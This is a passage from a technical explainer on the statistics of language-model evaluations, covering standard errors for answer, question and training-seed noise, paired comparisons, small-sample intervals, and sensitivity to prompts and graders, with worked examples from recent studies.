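The last column also shows the error bar of 4.6 points that a team would get if it mistakenly treated 120 answers to 30 questions as 120 independent results. This is too small, because repeating the same 30 questions can't reduce the error bar below 5.3 points. The correct procedure is to average the answers to each question and then apply the general formula to the 30 averages.

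If a model answers a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, the team can score it by the probability it gave to the correct option. This removes answer noise completely. It doesn't work for models that reason at length first, because their answer depends on the reasoning they happened to produce.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, because it turns answer noise into question noise and can shift the score. If the questions in Miller's case were true-or-false, the standard error on 30 questions at temperature zero would stay at 9.1 points, however often the team repeated the test.

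Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) show how large answer noise can be on short evals in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, sets of 30 and 40 competition problems, and report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They changed only the seed for the answers, not the training seed, so none of this variation is seed noise.

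Hochlehnert and colleagues call the 5 to 15 points standard deviations, but the upper end of that range is too high. With one independent answer to each of 30 questions, the standard deviation from answer noise cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their results table, which covers more models, the standard deviations on the AIME and AMC tests are mostly between 3 and 7 points and never above 9. The larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst of the 20 runs, since a standard deviation of 4 points would typically produce a gap of about 15. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

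Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found a much smaller spread. They trained models on the models' own majority answers and scored them on 32 answers per question. Across three repeats of the whole evaluation with different answer seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 AIME problems and 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 AMC problems. Averaging explains the smaller spread. One of Hochlehnert's models had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single runs on AIME 2024, and averaging 32 such runs would reduce it to 4.8/√32, or 0.85 points.

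Those small figures leave out other sources of noise. Gkountouras and colleagues also trained one AIME model four times with the same settings, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Question noise was larger still. They report that training raised the AIME 2024 score by 12.1 points, and resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from 5.3 to 19.8. Answer noise of about a point in each score would give an interval of only about ±3 points.

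### Accuracy on this eval or on questions like these

Whether a team should report the narrow spread or the wide one depends on the claim. NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy (on exactly these questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider universe of similar ones) leads to two different standard errors for the same score. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the answers vary:

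$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{K}}$$

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the *K* answers to question *i*, so the team needs at least two answers per question. For generalized accuracy, the team applies the general formula to the per-question averages.

The two standard errors differ for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the model with the 4.8-point standard deviation, which averaged 28.7% over ten runs on AIME 2024. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points, which gives an interval of about ±3 points. For generalized accuracy, the calculation starts with the total variance of a single run, which corresponds to a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the answer part of that variance leaves question noise of 6.7 points, and adding back a tenth of the answer part, because there were ten runs, gives a standard error of 6.9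 points. The interval is then ±13.5 points, from about 15% to 42%. Hochlehnert and colleagues report the score as 28.7 ± 4.8, where 4.8 is the standard deviation of single runs and not either standard error.

Most reports apply the general formula to one answer per question. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe of questions.

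To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use a *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the probability *p*<sub>ij</sub> that model *i* answers question *j* correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i-d_j,\qquad d_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and *d*<sub>j</sub> the question's difficulty. The analyst fits all the abilities and the spread of difficulties together. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed quantities, here the abilities, with random ones, the difficulties, which the analyst treats as draws from a bell curve.

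Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. It also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. A question that is much harder than its label is worth checking for a mistake in the answer key.

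The extra precision comes from assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST says the method works when the statistical model is well specified, and that it offers some ways to check this. The method also needs enough data. A single answer per question from a single language model is not enough to distinguish an inconsistent model from an eval whose questions vary widely in difficulty. No calculation can make hand-picked questions representative of a wider universe of questions.

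### Few questions and scores near 0 or 100%

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation fails when the test has few questions or the score is near either end of the scale. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which resamples the results, doesn't help because every resample also contains 30 correct answers.

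Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often different intervals cover the true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 evals with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evals did worse. They recommend two replacements. The first is the *Wilson interval*, which for a score *s* on *n* questions and *z* = 1.96 is

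$$\frac{s+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{\dfrac{z}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\,s(1-s)+z^2}$$

The second is a Bayesian interval. The analyst first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *r* right and *w* wrong answers, the probability distribution for the accuracy is Beta(1 + *r*, 1 + *w*), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Common statistical software computes both kinds of interval.

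| Right out of 30 | Normal interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) | Bayesian interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.1 to 67.9 | 33.2 to 66.8 | 33.1 to 66.9 |
| 27 | 79.3 to 100.7 | 74.4 to 96.5 | 74.2 to 96.4 |
| 29 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 83.3 to 99.2 |
| 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

The choice of interval makes little difference for scores in the middle of the scale. But at 29 out of 30, the normal interval extends past 100% and leaves out plausible accuracies between 83% and 90%.

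The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Wilson's interval also performed well without this advantage, so it is the better-supported choice for a plain right-or-wrong score. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of true accuracies, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as high as that of the normal interval.

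For small evals with clustered questions, they found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage. A Bayesian model that included the clusters did, though the test data again came from that same model. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, extends this approach to evals with several levels, such as repeated tries at tasks within subject areas. In a test on GAIA, it could handle tasks that models always or never solved. In a simpler comparison of two models, it gave differences similar to those from conventional tests, so the additional work is useful mainly when the data are sparse or have several levels.

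### No failures in 50 trials

Safety tests often produce results at the very end of the scale. Suppose a team makes 50 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and all of them fail. The observed rate is zero, and so is the normal standard error. To find out which true rates remain plausible, one can ask how high the rate *p* could be before a clean result became unlikely. The chance of no harmful answers in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit

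$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which for 50 attempts is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, here 6%. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such requests would pass the same test with a clean record about 60% of the time.

The 5.8% figure is a one-sided 95% limit, which suits the question of how bad the rate could be. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 7.1% by Wilson's formula and 7.0% by the Bayesian one. A report should state which it uses. A single harmful answer in the 50 attempts would raise the one-sided limit to 9.1%.

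| Attempts with no harmful answer | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A Bayesian analysis could start from the belief that a model with extensive safety training is unlikely to have a failure rate as high as 6%, and the limit would then be lower. But after a test without a single failure, the limit would depend heavily on that starting belief, which a skeptical reader may not share. Bowyer and colleagues use the even starting spread so that the eval results, not prior beliefs, determine the error bar.

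The limits in the table also assume that the attempts are independent. If the team tried each of ten prompts five times, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the team has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%. The clustered standard error does not reveal this, because it is also zero when every score is the same. The team would need either to estimate ρ from a model that sometimes fails the test or to use 50 different prompts.

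## Testing whether one model beats another

The team's standard error of 7.1 points for the gap between A and B came from treating the two scores as independent. They aren't, because both models answered the same 100 questions, and a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question first and calculates the standard error from those differences. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is B's score minus A's on question *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference, Miller gives

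$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose the team's results break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 7 |
| A wrong | 9 | 39 |

The difference is +1 on nine questions, −1 on seven and 0 on the other 84. These differences have a variance of 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. The 95% confidence interval now runs from −6 to +10 points instead of −12 to +16, and the minimum detectable difference at 80% power falls from 20 points to 11.

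The reduction comes from the last term in

$$\operatorname{Var}(b-a)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores on a question. The models produce their answers separately, so luck in answering adds nothing to the covariance, which is positive only if they tend to find the same questions easy. When both scores have the same standard error and the correlation between them is *r*, the paired standard error is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of one score. At *r* = 0 pairing gains nothing, and at *r* = 0.5 the difference is as precise as a single score. In the team's table *r* is 0.68.

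With right-or-wrong scores, one can also test the disagreements using the sign test (McNemar's test is the same idea). If neither model is better, each of the 16 disagreements is equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 7 happens 80% of the time. B would need to win at least 13 of the 16 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

*zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's input, reports two training runs of one recipe that scored 67.8% and 66.0% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. On 240 problems, only one of the two models was right, the first on 132 and the second on 108, which gives *p* = 0.14. The paired standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 if one ignores the pairing.

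### Combining pairing with repeated answers

Pairing and averaging remove different parts of the noise. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the models' chances of answering a given question correctly, and each model answers it *K* times, the variance of the per-question difference is

$$V_d=\operatorname{Var}(p_B-p_A)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A(1-p_A)]+\mathbb{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{K}$$

Pairing shrinks the question part, because *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> rise and fall together. Averaging shrinks the answer part. Wang works out the effect on HumanEval's 164 problems for models that solve about half of them:

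| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for *p* < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives the gap a team has to observe. If the true difference were equal to that gap, the observed gap would be smaller about half the time. At 80% power, the minimum detectable difference is about 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

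Wang also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two models, A and B, as they train from the same starting checkpoint. B's curve lies above A's throughout, but an unpaired analysis finds no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one answer per task gives a difference of 1.7 standard errors (*p* = 0.09). When Wang averages each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rises to 3.5 standard errors (*p* of about 0.0005).

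Those figures fit the formula. Wang estimates that the question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the answer part. At that ratio, averaging five answers should cut the total standard error to 47% of its original value and raise *z* from 1.7 to 3.6. The *z* of 3.5 may be somewhat too high, because Wang's method does not adjust for the clustering of tasks by software project. It also does not measure how the result would change with another training seed.

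Answer noise exceeded question noise in most of Wang's paired comparisons, which cover more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. Wang attributes this to language models learning from similar data by similar methods. Models of similar ability therefore succeed on similar questions, and most of the question noise cancels when their scores are compared. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed the same.

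Because that total is stable, readers without question-level results can still estimate the paired standard error of a difference. With one answer per question, it is roughly the standard error of one model's score. This rule fails when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the noise is nearer the unpaired level. Wang's data come only from evals that score correctness, so the rule may not hold for evals of, say, writing quality.

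Averaging over many answers per question also means comparing the models' chances of getting a single answer right, which may not reflect how people use them. Suppose A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and B has a 90% chance. B is far better on average, but if users take the majority vote of many answers, both models get nearly everything right. With enough answers per question, even a difference of a tenth of a point can become statistically significant, so the team has to decide separately how large a gain is worth having.

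### How many questions a comparison needs

For a true difference δ, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V_d}{\delta^2}$$

If the variance of the per-question differences, *V*<sub>d</sub>, is 0.16, detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.16/0.03², or about 1,400 questions. A 1-point gap takes nine times as many, about 12,600. For right-or-wrong scores, *V*<sub>d</sub> is close to the share of questions on which the models disagree, so a team can estimate it from any earlier pair of similar models. It was 0.18 for the two GSM8K runs.

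In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. The example assumes no answer noise, chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions give a difference variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses, so about 730 questions would be enough. The same error affects a second example, which has 198 questions and includes answer noise. With the correct variance, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, not from 13.2 to 7.5, as Miller reports.

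If questions share a source, the analyst sums the differences within each cluster and then squares each sum, as with a single score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether further training has changed a model's behavior, such as its willingness to accept being stopped. Kaplan counts one set of 180 prompts as 30 independent units because it consists of 30 questions, each in six wordings. Before comparing models, Kaplan compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. The team should do the same, because its interval includes both zero and a 10-point improvement.

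### Adding the training runs

The 1,400 questions are enough to compare two checkpoints. A claim about recipes needs a term for the training seed as well. With *R* training runs per recipe, the variance of the difference between the recipes' average scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference})=\frac{2V_{\text{seed}}}{R}+\frac{V_d}{n}$$

*V*<sub>seed</sub>, the seed variance on unlimited questions, appears twice, once for each recipe. The first step in computing *V*<sub>d</sub> is to average each recipe's scores on each question over its runs.

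Suppose the seed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 point, and *V*<sub>d</sub> is 0.16. In squared percentage points, the seed term is 2/*R* and the question term is 1,600/*n*. With one run per recipe, the two terms are equal at 800 questions, where the standard error is 2.0 points. An endless supply of questions would lower it only to 1.4, and the minimum detectable difference would still be 4 points. A team hoping to detect a 3-point gain therefore cannot do it with single runs:

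| Training runs per recipe | Questions needed to detect 3 points with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 10,900 |
| 3 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 1,700 |
| Unlimited | 1,400 |

Adding a third run per recipe reduces the number of questions needed by more than 7,000, whereas going from five runs to ten reduces it by about 400. Extra questions add little precision once *n* is well above *R* · *V*<sub>d</sub>/(2*V*<sub>seed</sub>). The table applies when the team already knows its seed noise. If the team has to estimate the noise from the same few runs, it needs the *t* distribution and more runs than the table shows.

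*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used so many test prompts that only training more models could make its comparisons more reliable. The study pretrained 1-billion-weight models three times on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing six models per recipe. It measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training, with 20 answers per prompt. A single model's failure rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points, about as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between recipes. When two recipes were compared using one model from each, they ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages in 23% of cases.

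With three pretraining runs per recipe, the standard error fell to 2.0 points. Repeating just the safety training, four times on one pretrained model, lowered it only to 2.9 points because the variance from pretraining remained.

A comparison can also have too few runs for a particular test. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two recipes with three runs each. Six scores can be split evenly between two recipes in 20 ways, and in two of these one recipe gets the three highest scores, so an exact rank test cannot give a *p* below 2/20, or 0.10. The rank test gave 0.10, while a *t*-test on the same runs gave 0.003 to 0.008 because it assumes bell-shaped scores. With four runs per recipe, the lowest possible *p* for the rank test is 0.029.

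Sometimes one can pair the training runs too. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares architectures with four seeds each by taking the difference between runs with the same seed. This lowers the standard error only if seeds that give better results for one recipe also tend to do so for the other. Chang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that in pretraining. When they repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, the new model's pattern of refusals resembled the original's only slightly more than a different-seed model's did. Pairing is more promising when both recipes continue from the same checkpoint, because they then share a training history.

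### How to avoid counting noise twice

Seed noise *s* measured on the eval, as in the team's five runs of A, also includes answer noise and chance differences in which questions each run gets right, so *s*² tends to overestimate *V*<sub>seed</sub>. The two GSM8K runs disagreed on 240 problems. If each disagreement were a coin toss, their scores would typically differ by 1.2 points even if the runs were equally able, which could account for much of the observed 1.8.

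The overstatement can be large. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that, for networks trained to convergence, the variance in accuracy between runs was 20 times as large on a fixed test set as on the wider population of examples, where the standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

The paired variance *V*<sub>d</sub>/*n* includes answer noise and run-to-run disagreements that are also in 2*s*², so adding the two counts them twice. For the team, 2*s*² is 5.0 squared points and the paired variance is 16. The correct total is between the larger of the two and their sum, so the standard error is between 4.0 and 4.6 points.

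The team can narrow this down if it has kept the question-level results of its repeated runs. Let *q* be the average share of questions on which two runs of the same recipe disagree. Then, approximately,

$$V_{\text{seed}}\approx s^2-\frac{q}{2n}$$

If two runs of A disagree on 4 of the 100 questions on average, the estimate is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 squared points. The total is then 16 + 2 × 0.5 = 17 squared points, so the standard error is 4.1 points. The estimate is rough when there are few runs, and if it is negative the team should use zero.

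Analysts can make a similar mistake when a model answers each question *K* times. The variance of the per-question averages already includes the answer noise divided by *K*, so adding a separate term for answer noise counts it twice. To estimate the variance due to the questions alone, an analyst has to subtract the remaining answer noise. When Wang tested this on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimate without the subtraction was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

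### Which noise counts

Researchers disagree about which of these variations the difference between two models should exceed. Madaan and colleagues want a gain to be larger than the differences between seeds before they conclude that one dataset or hyperparameter setting is better than another. They consider this seed noise closer to what one needs for comparing data mixes than a single model's confidence interval is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise compare every measured effect with the spread between seeds.

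Wang objects that all the reseeded models answer the same questions, so adding runs never reveals question noise. If a 100-question eval happens to suit recipe B, it will suit it every time. Wang also points out that seed noise can mislead, since one unlucky seed can make training fail and produce a highly significant difference between two runs of the same recipe.

Each position is right about some claims. The table separates the claims a team might make about B, using NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. The last column applies each standard error to the team's single runs.

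| Claim | Noise to include | Standard error | For the team (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run of B does better on this test | Answer noise | From repeated answers to the same questions | 0 if answers never vary |
| This run of B is better at such questions | Question and answer noise | Paired standard error | 4.0 |
| Recipe B does better on this test | Seed and answer noise | *s*√(2/*R*) | 2.2 |
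| Recipe B produces a better ability | All three | Combined formula | 4.1 |

Madaan's yardstick fits the third claim, and Wang's fits the second. An ablation is normally meant to support the fourth, because the team wants to use the recipe again and the model will face new questions. Either yardstick alone is too lenient for that claim.

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement about an image, using training sets of different sizes. With their original seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples lowered the error rate on 1,000 test items by 1.0 point, and the paired 95% interval, from 0.1 to 2.0, excluded zero. When they retrained with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97% and 4.03%, so the gain disappeared. One of the original checkpoints may really have been better than the other, as the paired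 test indicated, but the extra data was not the reason.

Wang applied the paired test to pairs of models that differed only in training seed. Differences were significant more often than the test's false-alarm rate allows on Natural Questions, and less often on HellaSwag. This matches the converted figures from Madaan and colleagues. On evals like Natural Questions, a paired test of single runs will make too many recipe changes look like improvements.

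*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) shows that ignoring variation between training runs or between test items can change the conclusion. The study used 25 training runs for each of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, an early language model, and measured the bias on 60 occupations. Its method, the Multi-Bootstrap, randomly draws new sets of runs and test items from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in bias. The one-sided *p*-value is the share of 1,000 such draws in which the difference has the opposite sign from the original.

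The *p*-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The second method would have looked clearly better by the seed yardstick alone, but 60 occupations were too few to show that it was. Wang's objection is decisive here. In Hoque and Hossain's case, with 1,000 test items, the seed was the deciding factor, so a team with a long eval and single runs should apply Madaan's seed yardstick first.

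### Comparing several models

Teams often compare more than two models on the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired test to this case with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. The analysis removes the effect of each question's overall difficulty, then tests whether the models' averages differ by more than the remaining noise would produce. With two models, it gives the same result as the paired test.

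Mandujano Reyes applied this test to six models with similar scores on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It gave *p* = 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for an analysis that ignored which question each score belonged to. A mixed model grouped only by subject lost most of this added precision, which comes from matching individual questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, and three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

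*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers a free Python library for such analyses. The library takes a table with one row for each pair of model and question, and returns the difference between models, its confidence interval and a *p*-value. It also has options for clustered questions and sample-size planning. Chandrahas used it to check a published ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction. The test had to be unpaired because only average scores were public. With question-level results, a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

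Both methods treat each model as fixed, so a team that enters five runs of A and five of B as ten models gets a comparison of ten checkpoints. To compare the two training recipes, it can use the library that Sellam and colleagues released, which resamples both the runs and the questions.

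## Checking whether prompts, graders and test machinery drive the result

The team's standard error of 4.1 points applies to a single prompt, grading method and set of machines. To find out whether any of these favors one model, the team tests the same two checkpoints under a different set-up, without retraining, and sees whether the gap between them changes.

The team should first repeat the original set-up unchanged, because random variation in the answers can by itself move the gap between the two models. It should then change one thing at a time for both models, such as the grader, the prompt wording, the answer format, the time limit or the server, starting with regrading saved answers because that takes the least work. After that, it should change several things together, because their effects don't simply add up. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs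 of harmless-looking changes to MMLU prompts and found that some pairs cut a small model's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did.

To test whether a new set-up has altered the gap, the team can use pairing again. With *d*<sub>i</sub> again the difference between the models on question *i*, the change is

$$e_i=d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}$$

and the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the *e*<sub>i</sub> divided by √*n*. Suppose a new wording turns B's 2-point lead into a 1-point deficit, with *e*<sub>i</sub> equal to +1 on nine questions and −1 on twelve. The standard error is 4.6 points, so a 3-point swing is no evidence that the wording favors either model in general.

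Suppose the team tries five wordings and B's lead is +2, −1, +4, +1 and −2 points. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4. A comparison that uses only one wording has a standard error between 4.1 points and √(4.1² + 2.4²), or 4.8, depending on how much noise the 4.1 and 2.4 figures share. The team would report that B leads by 0.8 points on average, that its lead ranges from −2 to +4, and that it trails under two of the five wordings.

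*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of check on a system in which five language-model agents answer questions about Korean policy reports. It compares the five agents with a simple search-and-answer system on 100 questions, using another language model as the judge. The table shows the five-agent system's lead in correctness, which the judge scored from 0 to 2.

| Evaluation | Lead | 95% interval |
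|---|---|---|
| First run only | +0.150 | includes zero |
| Average of three runs | +0.060 | −0.080 to +0.200 |
| Same runs, without the 10 unanswerable questions | +0.141 | +0.015 to +0.274 |
| Judge sees only the answer, not the system's working | −0.010 | −0.157 to +0.130 |
| Another language model generates the answers | −0.118 | −0.283 to +0.047 |

A paper that reported only the third row would have claimed a significant gain in correctness. The researchers call a result robust only if every combination of choices they tried gives an interval on the same side of zero. The system's lead in completeness, unlike its gain in correctness, met this standard across all 12 combinations. Because the combinations share questions and answers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 separate experiments.

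### How much prompt wording matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of each prompt fixed and varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. With ten random formats for each of 53 classification tasks, the median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. The range of ten values is typically about three standard deviations, so the median gap corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points.

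The prompt format also sometimes changed which model scored higher. One comparison used two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A paired test under one format cannot detect these reversals because it holds the format fixed.

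In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions. Model rankings were strongly similar across paraphrases on only two of the 25 tasks in their main analysis. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%.

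These studies mostly used rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on most tasks. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity, because a model can know the answer but give it in a form the scorer doesn't recognize. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, then had a language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

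On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with 12 values and that standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit. The table shows how closely the rankings of the same four open models matched across templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

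| Eval | Probability scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Scoring therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement on ARC-Challenge but leaves a good deal of it unexplained on GPQA-Diamond. On mathematics problems, rules that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with an agreement of 0.96 for both, so the judge isn't essential.

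When people checked a sample of the answers, 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the rest, changing the template improved some results and worsened others, so the average barely moved. This offsetting helps explain why recent studies seem to disagree. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to prompt changes, and more than a quarter in commercial models. They count every question that flips between right and wrong, whereas a comparison of two models depends on the average score. They also ran each prompt only once, so their figures include random variation in the answers and are upper limits on the effect of prompt changes.

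Their results for average scores are more directly useful. For each type of change, they took the prompt version that hurt a model most and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice evals:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing or merged words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
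| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These are losses under the worst version, so a typical change would cause a smaller loss. GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is still hard to dismiss. A single change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, although a swap between two nearly tied models is enough to count as an altered ranking.

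Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a much smaller effect on MMLU. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit and were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) similarly finds that vague prompts cause a significant part of prompt sensitivity, and that full instructions raise scores and reduce variation.

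Small evals can make a model look sensitive to the prompt when it isn't. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. On 77 questions, a model with 8 billion weights scored 53%, 60% and 70%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). On 1,037 other questions from the same test, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed that the prompts were equivalent to within 2 points, but both models scored about 98% or more, which left little room for a difference.

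For large current models that receive clear instructions, a change of wording usually moves the average score by a point or two, while a prompt that breaks the answer format can move it by tens of points. Agents may be more fragile. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on more than 500 runs of 14 models, reports that agents often cope with real technical failures but have trouble with reworded requests. The older results still matter for ablations, because ablation models are often about as small as the ones Sclar and colleagues tested, and developers often score them by probability.

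### How much the grader matters

When no answer key exists, as with harmful or open-ended answers, developers often use a language model as the judge. Messing's framework, *total evaluation error*, adds the choice of judge and prompt to the usual error bar. For *N* questions, *V* prompt wordings and *M* judges, its main terms are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{judge}}}{VM}$$

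The terms with two names capture cases such as a judge that is unusually strict about one question. Messing treats questions and prompts as random draws from a larger set, but treats judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately. The formula still adds the spread between judges, so the interval allows for a different judge. If a claim concerns only the judges used, the interval is too wide, and in Messing's simulations it covered the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

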